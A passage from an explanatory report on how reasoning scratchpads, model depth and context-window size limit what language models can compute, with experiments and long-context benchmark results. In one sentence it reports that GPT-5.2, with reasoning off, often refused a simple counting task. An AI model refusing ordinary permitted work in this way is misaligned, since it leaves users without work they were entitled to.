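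These proofs idealise the transformer slightly. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, for example, split attention equally among the best-matching tokens and use a modified form of the usual normalisation step. The proofs also assume that the whole scratchpad fits in the window. Under those assumptions, and if TC0 differs from NC1 as conjectured, a scratchpad that grows linearly with the input lets a transformer solve problems it couldn't solve without one. Current models already often write thousands of tokens before answering, so a forecast can't count this step as a future gain.

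### How short a scratchpad can be

Other proofs set a minimum length for the scratchpad. Amiri and colleagues show that if each attention operation picks out a single token, then parity, multiplication, finding a median and finding a route through a network all need a scratchpad whose length is at least proportional to the input's. Their proof fixes some of the input so that attention always lands on the fixed part. If the scratchpad is much shorter than the input, fixing a little more determines everything the model writes, while much of the input can still vary. But the parity of a string depends on every bit, so the model must get some strings wrong.

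*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) derives linear minimums for scratchpad length from a different assumption. It assumes that, wherever the text is split in two, only a limited amount of information can cross the split each time the model produces a token. Under this limit, route-finding needs a scratchpad at least proportional to the number of links, and deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s needs one at least proportional to the string's length. The second result seems to conflict with the standard theory, in which a single MAJORITY gate solves the problem. But when the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning, its accuracy on this task fell to chance as strings grew towards 101 digits. So even if a problem is in TC0, a model in use may not be able to solve it in one pass.

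Some problems need far fewer scratchpad tokens. Following a chain of *k* references through a long list, for example, takes only *k*, however long the list is. When the minimum number of tokens grows linearly with input length, a model with a fixed limit on reasoning length will fail once the input is long enough. The maximum problem size rises gradually, in proportion to that limit.

### More layers instead of more text

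If a scratchpad helps mainly by adding steps in sequence, more layers should help too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can recognise any regular language when its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The number of layers then grows as fast as the number of rounds needed to merge the swaps in pairs. The network can get deeper without new weights by repeating the same block of layers.

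By one estimate, 32 layers, a typical number for a small open model, are enough to recognize regular languages on strings of up to 107 tokens. Every four extra layers double that length, so 80 layers are enough for about 440,000 tokens. For deciding whether two points in a network are connected, the limit is 128 points with 32 layers and 2.1 billion with 80. Making the layers wider is far less efficient, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length. In training experiments, the depth that models needed to learn hard regular languages closely matched the theory.

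This weakens the case for a hard threshold in practice. A single pass fails on the swap problem only when the list is too long for the number of layers, and 80 layers are in principle enough for a very long list. However, a user can lengthen a scratchpad for one difficult question, whereas a standard model's depth is fixed before training. Logarithmic depth is also probably not enough for some problems in P, such as working out everything that follows from a long list of if-then rules, for which nobody knows a fast parallel method.

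### How much information a window can hold

The scratchpad results assume that the window never fills up. Suppose instead that a system keeps working by overwriting old text and has no other memory. Its next step depends only on the *s* tokens currently in the window. With a vocabulary of *V* different tokens, there are *V*^*s* possible windows, and the system can't be in more states than that. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) counts a model's states in the same way. In bits, the most the window can hold is

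*s* × log₂(*V*).

A window of one million tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most 1,000,000 × 16.6 bits, or about 2 megabytes. The KV cache is far larger, but the model computes it from the tokens, so it contains no extra information. The practical limit is lower because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. If only about 20 tokens could sensibly come next at each point, the window would hold about 540 kilobytes.

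This limit makes some tasks impossible. Suppose the system reads one 20-megabyte file, then another, and has to report whether they are identical. When it starts the second file, it can have kept at most 2 megabytes of information about the first. There are more possible files than states, so at least two different first files leave the system in the same state. If the second file is identical to one of those two, the system can't tell whether it matches the file it read first.

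*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) proves that a model with a fixed window that repeatedly summarises its history, a process called compaction, can recognise only regular languages. It therefore can't compare two arbitrarily long texts, recognise palindromes of every length or check the addition of arbitrarily long numbers. The result doesn't apply to a system that can reread its sources, such as an agent with both texts on disk.

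### No special window size

Adding memory makes new problems solvable, and there is no particular size at which this starts. The space hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, shows that for almost any rate *s*(*n*) at which memory might grow with the input, some problems can be solved with memory proportional to *s*(*n*) but not with memory that grows more slowly. The proof constructs a problem where the input is a program's description and the task is to run the program on that description and give the opposite answer. A program whose memory grows more slowly can't solve this, because when given its own description it would have to give the opposite of its own answer.

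The theorem carries over directly to context windows. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer with a window of *s*(*n*) tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with *s*(*n*) cells of tape, provided that the window is at least as long as the input. In the proof, the window works as a queue, and the contents of the tape circulate through it as the model reads the oldest token and adds a new one at the end at each step. The same weights work for every window length, although the position encoding has to be adjusted.

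The theorem ignores constant factors, so it doesn't cover doubling a window, but the count of states does, because a window twice as long can hold a random string twice as long. Theory gives no reason to expect a jump at any particular length, whether one million tokens or one billion, but it doesn't rule one out. The problems in the proof are artificial, and nobody knows how much memory the tasks people care about require. If many of those tasks need about the same amount, rather than evenly spread amounts as imagined earlier, there could be a break in trend when windows reach that length.

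### A small memory and a lot of time

Li and Wang's result also shows that a window only has to hold what a computation needs at any one moment, so it can be shorter than the computation itself. A solver for a sliding-block puzzle, for example, may examine millions of positions but needs to keep only a few in memory. Li and Wang cite a 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams that any computation of *t* steps can run in memory proportional to √(*t* log *t*). Ignoring constant factors, a trillion-step computation could run in about six million memory cells, although the memory-saving version can take vastly longer.

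Ordinary scratchpads miss this opportunity because they keep every line. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to mark where a piece of reasoning starts and where its answer begins. When the piece is finished, the software deletes the reasoning and keeps the answer. On logic problems with ten variables, this cut the longest text the model had to hold from 151,661 tokens to 649. A model with 25 million weights and a window of 2,048 tokens solved 97% of large "Einstein puzzles", in which clues determine who lives in which house. The training examples came from running known algorithms, so the models didn't have to discover for themselves what was safe to delete.

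A system can carry out longer computations if it keeps unfinished work outside the window. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study models that pause, store their text externally, pass a subtask to a fresh copy of themselves and receive only the answer. With a window of size *S*, such a model can carry out computations whose length is exponential in *S*. A model that only summarises within one continuous text can't match this, unless some widely held conjectures are false. But the number of paused texts may also be exponential in *S*, and each copy still needs a window long enough for what it has to read.

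### External memory and universal computation

A system that can run any algorithm is computationally universal. A model with only a fixed window can't be universal, because it has a finite number of states. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that adding an external memory removes this limit. The memory was a dictionary of names and values. On each cycle, a short program fetched the next prompt from the dictionary, filled in any stored values, sent the prompt to Google's Flan-U-PaLM model and saved the values in the reply. With the right prompts and no change to the model's weights, this setup simulated a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. It used few enough different prompts that Schuurmans could check the model's reply to each one.

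*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reports that a model can be universal with only an unlimited scratchpad, so even the dictionary may be unnecessary. Cui and colleagues use its results to show how much a system's computational power depends on the rules for handling text outside the window. If a two-token window slides along a string and the system removes one token from the front for every token it adds at the end, the string never gets longer. The system then has the power of a Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to the input length. If the system can add two tokens for each one it removes, the string can grow without limit and the system can become universal.

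A two-token window is useless for almost any practical purpose, so universality is a very weak requirement. Cui and colleagues also point out that a system with access to a Python interpreter is universal whatever model it contains. Flan-U-PaLM met this requirement years ago without becoming able to do a skilled person's job. Moving from finite to unlimited memory crosses a hard threshold in theory, but every physical memory is finite. In practice, a memory tool makes the limit depend on disk size and the time available for lookups instead of window size.

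### What the proofs leave out

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Parity, for example, is in TC0, and theorists have constructed transformers that compute it in one pass, but trained transformers fail on long strings unless they have a scratchpad. Amiri and colleagues attribute this failure to parity's sensitivity, since changing any single bit changes the answer. Weights that solve such a problem in one pass have to be so exact that a slight change ruins them, and training rarely finds weights like that. With a scratchpad, each step depends on only a few tokens. Scratchpads can therefore help even with problems that one pass could in principle solve, a benefit that the theory of expressive power doesn't predict.

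Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that ordinary gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to solve problems like the swap example by tracking rearrangements with a scratchpad. But the trained model is reliable only up to a constant multiple of the length it saw in training, because irrelevant steps in the list draw attention away from the right one. On tasks where exactly one action leads from each state to each other state, the model can handle much longer lists. For the harder rearrangement task, the researchers could increase the length the model handled by training it on its own solutions and doubling the length each round. In that setting, the useful length of the scratchpad depends on training as well as on the space available.

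The proofs also assume that every step is correct. A model that writes each row of the swap table with 99.9% accuracy, and never corrects its mistakes, gets a list of 1,000 swaps completely right only 37% of the time. General constructions are more likely to fail because they take so many steps. Li and Wang's method may need tokens in proportion to the algorithm's running time multiplied by its memory, so a million steps with a thousand memory cells could take a billion tokens. Even one error per million tokens would then make a correct run almost impossible. Tomlinson and colleagues mention a simple model by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which breaking a problem into more steps first raises accuracy and then lowers it as errors accumulate.

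A model may also fail to use a method it is capable of using. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning and told it to count the 1s in a string one by one, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total. With built-in reasoning on, it almost always got the answer right.

Finally, many real tasks may not need the extra power. A proof that a problem is outside TC0 is about solving it correctly for every input, with no limit on length. Tracking a chess game counts as hard in this sense because the proof allows games of any length, but few real games last more than a couple of hundred moves. Whether a particular network can follow a game of that length in one pass depends on its depth and training, and has to be tested experimentally.

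## Experiments on scratchpads and longer reasoning

Researchers tested scratchpads before most of this theory existed. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues had a language model write out intermediate steps before answering, and its accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for such steps in ordinary language, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It beat direct answers only in models with at least about 68 billion weights. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, recounts both results and reports a gain of 60 percentage points on GSM8K in a model with 8 billion weights. The size at which scratchpads start to help therefore depends on how developers train a model, and has fallen a lot since 2022.

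### Tasks that need steps and tasks that do not

Kurtulush gave five standard tests to three open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. In one condition the model had to answer within a few tokens, usually 32, which left no room for working. In the other it could write up to 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning. Theory suggests that a scratchpad should help on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, because both require calculations that depend on one another. A scratchpad should make little difference on MMLU, which has exam questions on 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, because both mostly ask for facts.

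In line with this division, reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on the two maths tests and by 0 to 5 points on the other two. The maths gains were about as large when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the word problems, so the models were not just recalling answers from training. The results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, can be broken down further by the number of calculations each GSM8K problem needs.

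| Calculations needed | Number of problems | Correct without working | Correct with a scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Accuracy with a scratchpad hardly falls on the longer problems, though it should fall steeply if they were simply harder in every way. The drop after three calculations suggests a limit on how much this model can do without writing anything down, but not a strict one, since the model still gets 18% of the next group right. On MATH the decline is more even, from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more. The limit also varies between models. Without written working, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 23% of GSM8K, while the 32-billion-weight one, which has more than twice as many layers, solved 40%.

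The study has several weaknesses. Kurtulush sorted the tests into kinds by rough judgement, and a language model's classifications of individual questions often differed from that sorting. The models already scored 69% to 95% on the factual tests without reasoning, which left less room for improvement. On a fifth test, writing short Python functions, reasoning before answering raised the largest model's score by 23 points and lowered the smallest model's by 29, which Kurtulush doesn't explain. The comparison also can't separate the effects of memory and computing time, because a model that writes more tokens gets more of both.

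### One long chain or many short ones

A user can also spend extra tokens on many short attempts and take a vote. The total computation may be the same as in one long attempt, but no attempt can build on another. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a task where each step depends on the one before. The model receives a shuffled list of links that form two separate networks, a starting point and two possible destinations. It has to say which destination the starting point connects to, and guessing is right 50% of the time.

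The simplest version has two plain paths of *L* links each. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that a method which looks up one point's neighbours at a time can always answer after *L* − 1 lookups, but does no better than guessing with (*L* − 2)/2 lookups or fewer. Voting doesn't help, because many guesses carry no more information than one. The proof treats a chain of thought as a series of such lookups, a plausible simplification that hasn't been proven for transformers.

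A harder version adds junctions with a short route, a long route and a dead end. The researchers trained small transformers to write different kinds of chain. A transformer trained to write only the shortest route couldn't tell which way to turn, so it effectively guessed, with a success rate of about 1 in 3 × 4^(*d*−1) when the task had *d* sections. With five sections, that is 1 in 768. It would need about 530 attempts for an even chance of getting at least one right, and each further section would multiply that number by about four. A transformer trained to search, by following one route and backing up when it failed, solved the task perfectly in a single longer chain.

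Three open reasoning models with 32 billion weights behaved similarly. They did no better than guessing until they had written roughly 1,000 tokens, many of them describing their approach before starting. After that, accuracy rose steeply, but further increases in length helped less and less, and using extra tokens for voting became more effective.

Training can also teach a model to use a longer scratchpad. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a small model that had learned to write direct routes and retrained it on its own correct answers. After four rounds, the share of valid routes on three-section networks rose from 21% to 92%, and the chains grew longer as the model came to rely on backtracking.

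### How accuracy changes with length

For reasoning models in general, accuracy tends to rise as their reasoning gets longer, then level off and sometimes fall. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this inverted U from several studies, and *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the decline as a stage at which output becomes unstable and repetitive.

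On the text classification tasks in *TextReasoningBench* (2026), Qwen3-8B gained less from each doubling of the token count as its runs got longer. Its score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 between 72,000 and 124,000 tokens per run, or about 10 points per doubling. It rose to 0.78 at 582,000 tokens, less than 2 points per doubling, and fell to 0.69 at 2.2 million. GPT-5 scored 0.89 at both 299,000 and 1.5 million tokens. These scores come from different prompting methods, including voting and branching searches, so the method may explain Qwen3-8B's fall better than the length does.

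Longer reasoning does little to improve accuracy on factual questions, because it can't supply a fact that the model's weights don't contain. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its higher effort setting, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy rose 3% to 5% between low and medium effort on one test, and no further at high effort. Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6% when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the lower limit had cut them off mid-reasoning.

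The downward part of the curve is harder to interpret. Some of the evidence comes from sampling many answers and sorting them by length. Models write more when they make a mistake and backtrack, so longer answers can be less accurate even if the extra length did no harm. But extra length can also do harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that models often reach a correct answer, keep going and end on a wrong one. Accuracy still rose overall with more computation, but stayed below what the same models would have achieved by stopping at their first correct answer. Identifying that stopping point requires knowing the right answer in advance, so the comparison measures how much accuracy models lose by failing to stop there.

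### Long reasoning in a small window

In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues separated memory from computing time by letting a model reason for longer without holding more text. Their model, with 1.5 billion weights, worked in a window of about 8,000 tokens. Each time the window filled, the software deleted everything except the question, the first 100 or so tokens of the reasoning, and the last 4,000 or so. Training rewarded correct final answers, so the model had to learn to keep any information it still needed within those last tokens.

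With a total of 24,000 reasoning tokens, this model matched or slightly beat one trained in the usual way with all 24,000 in view. When the researchers allowed more tokens than in training, the ordinary model stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while the small-window model kept improving up to 128,000. It needed as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some competition problems, about 17 times what its window could hold.

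The researchers also kept the total at 24,000 tokens and shrank the window. With a 4,000-token window, accuracy was only slightly lower. With 2,000 tokens, it was clearly lower throughout training, though it still rose above the model's starting accuracy. For these maths problems, a few thousand tokens of memory were nearly enough, and most of the further gain came from additional steps. This fits the theoretical result that a long computation may need only a small memory.

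Larger models needed a somewhat larger window. Without any special training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b kept most of its usual accuracy with a window of 16,000 tokens and lost more with 8,000. Aghajohari and colleagues also tried to defeat the small-window method with crosswords, where the model has to remember every word it has filled in. The method remained competitive but showed clearer limits. How much memory helps reasoning therefore depends on how much work in progress the model has to carry forward.

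### Steps with nothing written in them

The opposite test puts tokens that carry no information between the question and the answer, like the dots in Amiri and colleagues' parity experiment. If dots helped as much as written reasoning, the extra computing time alone would explain the benefit. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced a model's reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest chain it had sampled for the question, and accuracy did not improve. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but the problems it tested could be split into parts that a model can work on in parallel.

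More recent large models benefit from filler without being trained to use it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer immediately after filler text that only counted upwards.

| Filler counts up to | Generated arithmetic | Easy competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| 30 | 56.5% | 49.0% |
| 100 | 58.7% | 50.5% |
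| 300 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 1,000 | 55.5% | 51.5% |
| 3,000 | not tested | 50.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from a small amount of filler, and adding more leaves scores flat or lowers them. With 12,000 tokens of real reasoning, the same model solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so filler produced only about an eighth of the improvement that reasoning did. Repeating the question five times worked as well as counting to 300. Filler did not help every model. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the arithmetic problems from 53% to 32%, while repeating the question raised it to 68%.

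Filler tokens help less than written reasoning because the network processes them in parallel. *Think before you speak* (2023), which tested special "pause" tokens, explains that such tokens add width to the computation without adding sequential steps. A result that forms in the last layer at one dot can't reach the first layer at the next dot unless the model writes it down.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler dots store information, so they give a model extra memory as well as extra computing time. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on chains of simple equations from 31% to 61%, but only from 21% to 24% on questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The researchers translated the network's internal values at each dot into the nearest words and numbers.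 The first atomic number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was not.

To check that the model was using these values, Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored keys and values for the dots with those from a different question. In a task that added a given number to one remembered fact, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the KV cache can hold intermediate results even when the visible text contains none. Filler tests therefore don't separate the effect of more computing time from the effect of more storage. Filler doesn't let the model put an intermediate result back through the network from the beginning, and the gap between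 51% and 90.6% suggests how much doing so helps on easy competition maths.

### Damaging the written steps

If the content of written steps matters, changing them should change the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately, to find where the final answer settled. Depending on the test, it settled 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b and 13% to 23% for Google's gemma-4-26B.

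They then changed numbers by up to five in gpt-oss-20b's working on competition problems. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the settling point and made the model answer from there, it kept its original answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after that point. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The model evidently relied much more on the values it recorded while the answer was forming than on what it wrote afterwards, even when the later text seemed to be checking the result.

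Tests of this kind can mislead when the reasoning states the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked solutions, and the accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights fell from 97% to 21%. After Garcia removed the sentence stating the answer, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. When correct working was followed by a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion weights usually repeated the wrong answer, whereas one with 32 billion did so about 1% of the time. Some of the loss in Scalena and colleagues' experiment could have the same cause, since the sentence at which an answer settles may also state it.

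Models usually recover when their reasoning is corrupted, provided they can keep reasoning afterwards. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and Wikipedia paragraphs at five points in the reasoning of nine open models, using problems that all of them could solve. The models still reached the right answer in nearly all cases, often after writing "Wait" and correcting themselves, but recovering took extra tokens. A Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning of one strong model, QwQ-32B, 167% longer, while a wrong step made it 16% longer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes similar resilience to redundancy, since other steps often contain enough information to recover the answer. The question also remains in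 the context window, so a model can redo the work.

In a further test, von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's disrupted reasoning from 30% of the way through. A weak model with 1.5 billion weights succeeded on 65% of problems when continuing its own reasoning and 67% when continuing QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97% when continuing the weak model's. Starting from QwQ-32B's reasoning barely helped the weak model, so its main limitation was its ability to continue the reasoning.

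### Sudden answers and smooth averages

A model often settles on an answer abruptly within a single piece of reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, Scalena and colleagues found that the most influential sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. They studied only cases in which reasoning raised confidence a lot, which makes large jumps more likely. But the jump comes at a different place in each problem, so accuracy averaged over hundreds of problems can still rise gradually as reasoning gets longer.

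The two-path task comes closest to a hard threshold, because a model does no better than guessing when its chain is too short. But this threshold rises with the size of the problem, as do the minimum scratchpad lengths that theorists have proved, so no single chain length is enough to solve all networks.

Sudden failures can mislead in the same way as sudden gains. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes earlier work in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed completely once puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi passed a certain complexity. Solving that puzzle with *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of puzzles with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, so accuracy on whole puzzles can collapse even when accuracy per move stays the same. A constant error rate would not explain why the models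 also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder.

For multi-step maths and route-finding, the experiments suggest that writing out intermediate steps can make a model useful in practice when it otherwise wouldn't be. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 23% of school word problems without writing out its working and 91% with it, enough to turn a model nobody would use for the job into one many people would. The experiments show no such change for factual recall, and the evidence on writing code is mixed. None of these experiments can show a break in trend, because they vary how existing models reason instead of tracking the best available performance over time.

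These results also give little reason to expect a similar gain from much longer windows on problems of this kind. Even 140,000 tokens of reasoning fit easily into a one-million-token window, and the small-window experiments needed only a few thousand tokens at a time. If a very long window makes something new possible, it is more likely to do so on tasks where the material itself is long.

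## Long-context benchmarks and the gap between stated and effective length

A model's effective context length matters more for new capabilities than its stated window does, because text that the model can't use reliably adds little to its working memory. Researchers estimate effective length from long-context benchmarks, and the results depend heavily on the test. For one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, estimates range from about 8,000 tokens to 877,000.

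### Finding a planted fact

The best-known test is the needle in a haystack. A tester inserts one unrelated sentence, the needle, into a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The engineer Greg Kamradt popularised the test in late 2023, using essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. His needle was the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He varied the length of the text and the position of the needle to map where a model found the sentence and where it missed it.

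Models soon became very good at this test. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro found more than 99% of needles in texts of up to a million tokens. But the test is easier than most work with long documents. The question and the needle both mention San Francisco, so the model only has to match words. The needle also stands out from its surroundings, and the model never has to combine two passages to answer.

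A low score can also understate what a model can do. In Anthropic's own run of the test, Claude 2.1 answered only 27% of the questions correctly. The figure rose to 98% when Anthropic started the model's answer with a phrase introducing the most relevant sentence in the text. The model could evidently find the needle, but its training had made it unlikely to base an answer on a single out-of-place remark.

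NoLiMa (short for "no literal matching"), a 2025 benchmark by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removes the words shared by the question and the needle. In one example, the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its stated window. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text accuracy by that length. They had the knowledge they needed, since they could answer the same questions when the text was short.

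### How researchers calculate an effective length

Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia released RULER in 2024 to test more than simple search. It has 13 tasks in four groups. The search tasks include several needles at once or surround the right one with similar wrong ones. In a tracing task, the model must follow a chain of statements scattered through the text, such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2", to find every variable that equals 12345. Counting tasks require the model to use the whole input to find the most frequent words in a long list. In the remaining tasks, the model answers ordinary questions about a few relevant documents mixed in with many irrelevant ones.

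RULER tests models at 4,000 tokens and at each doubling up to 128,000. Hsieh and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest of these at which its average score is at least 85.6%. They took that figure from an older model, Llama-2-7B, which scored 85.6% at 4,000 tokens. A version of GPT-4 with a 128,000-token window got these scores:

| Input length in tokens | GPT-4's average score |
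|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6% |
| 8,000 | 96.3% |
| 16,000 | 95.2% |
| 32,000 | 93.2% |
| 64,000 | 87.0% |
| 128,000 | 81.2% |

GPT-4's effective length is 64,000 tokens, half its window, at the 85.6% threshold. It would be 16,000 at a 95% threshold and the full 128,000 at 80%. The right threshold depends on the use. Someone checking whether a contract contains a dangerous clause may need 99%, while someone looking for ideas in a pile of reports may be happy with 80%.

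Changing the task can matter even more. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which also has a 128,000-token window, has an effective length of 64,000 tokens on RULER and 2,000 on NoLiMa. The NoLiMa length is 32 times shorter even though its threshold is lower than RULER's. NoLiMa's threshold is 85% of the model's own score on short texts, or about 80% for this model.

A fixed accuracy threshold and one set relative to a model's short-text score can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model scores 78% on short inputs and 77% at a million tokens, while another falls from 99% to 81%. With a fixed threshold of 80%, the first model has no effective length, and the second can use the full million tokens. With a threshold of 85% of the short-text score, the first model passes at a million tokens and the second fails, because it would need 84%. A user choosing between them should probably look at the fixed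 threshold. A researcher who wants to know how much accuracy a model loses as its input grows should use the relative one, because a fixed threshold also penalises low accuracy on short inputs.

### Epoch AI's estimates from 2025

In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated effective lengths for dozens of models. It used a fixed 80% threshold and combined Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of stories up to 192,000 tokens long, with MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution).

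In MRCR, the model receives a long conversation in which a user has asked for many short pieces of writing, sometimes repeating a request. For example, the conversation might contain several poems about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce the second one. Searching for the word "tapir" finds all of them, so the model also needs to work out their order. Versions of the test have two, four or eight matching passages, only one of which is correct.

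Epoch AI used the two-passage version, partly because it had the most data. Guessing raises scores more in this version than in those with more passages. A model that knew the right passage 60% of the time and picked one of the two at random otherwise would score 80%. With eight passages, it would have to know the right one 77% of the time to get the same score.

For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length, and then found the length at which the line crosses 80%. If accuracy starts at *a* and falls by *b* percentage points with each doubling, then

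accuracy = *a* − *b* × log₂(length), so 80% length = 2^((*a* − 80) ÷ *b*).

The final figure for each model is an average over the two benchmarks. The results include these:

| Model | Stated window | 80% length | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 200,000 | 2,530 | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 130,000 | 14,693 | 11% |
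| o3 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 1 million | 876,930 | 88% |

Llama 4 Scout had the longest window in the data and one of the shortest effective lengths, at 464 tokens. Its fitted accuracy was below 80% for any input longer than that, or about a page, but this doesn't mean that it ignored everything after the 464th token. Much of the shortfall may come from the difficulty of the questions, and Scout might look considerably better by a relative threshold. Still, its ten-million-token window did not make it good at tasks that other models could do with much smaller windows.

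The Gemini figure is uncertain for different reasons. It is far beyond the length of the longest story in Fiction.liveBench, so it comes partly from extending the fitted line past the data, which Epoch AI acknowledges is less reliable. It also depends on using the two-passage version of MRCR. On the eight-passage version, the same model scored above 80% only at the 8,000-token setting.

Small differences in accuracy can produce large differences in the estimated effective length, especially for the best models, whose accuracy falls slowly as length increases. Suppose a model scores 90% at 1,000 tokens and loses two points with each doubling. It reaches 80% at 32,000 tokens. If its measured accuracy were two points higher at every length, it would reach 80% at 64,000. If the model instead lost only one point per doubling, it would reach 80% at about a million tokens, and the same two-point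 change would raise that to four million.

This may help explain why the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Pro vary so much. Two entries with 25 March in their version names have 80% lengths of 122,505 and 13,643 tokens. The May version has 25,747, and the June version has 876,930. Missing data adds to the noise, because only 30 of the 56 models had results on both benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimated the missing result for the others from the one it had. Among the models with both results, the length on one benchmark accounted for only 37% of the variation in the other, on a logarithmic scale. A single effective length therefore leaves out much of what determines how well a model will do on a new task.

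### What reasoning adds

Four models appear in the data twice, once with "8k" in the version name. This most likely refers to a limit of 8,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer, because users can set such a limit for all four models. If so, reasoning made a large difference.

| Model | 80% length, unlabelled entry | 80% length, "8k" entry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,341 | 11,250 | 4.8 |
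| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,611 | 13,533 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,530 | 10,562 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, May version | 18,442 | 141,892 | 7.7 |

If the reading is right, up to 8,000 tokens of scratchpad let Gemini 2.5 Flash handle about 123,000 more tokens of input at the same accuracy. This is plausible for MRCR, where a model can list the matching passages in order before choosing one. A scratchpad and a long window would then complement each other, because notes near the end of the text make scattered material easier to use.

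The comparison is not a clean experiment, though, because the two entries for a model may rest on different benchmarks, with the missing one estimated. Some of the gap would then come from the estimate. A fivefold increase in length also overstates the change in accuracy behind it. If a model loses four points per doubling of length, an improvement of about nine points at every length is enough to multiply its 80% length by five.

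### Retrieval at a million tokens in 2026

The eight-passage version of MRCR, on which the best model of mid-2025 managed only 8,000 tokens, is now close to solved at lengths near a million. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 76%, mentioned earlier, came from this test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 with a window of 1.05 million tokens, went further. Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*, gives OpenAI's scores on the second version of the test:

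| Input length | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

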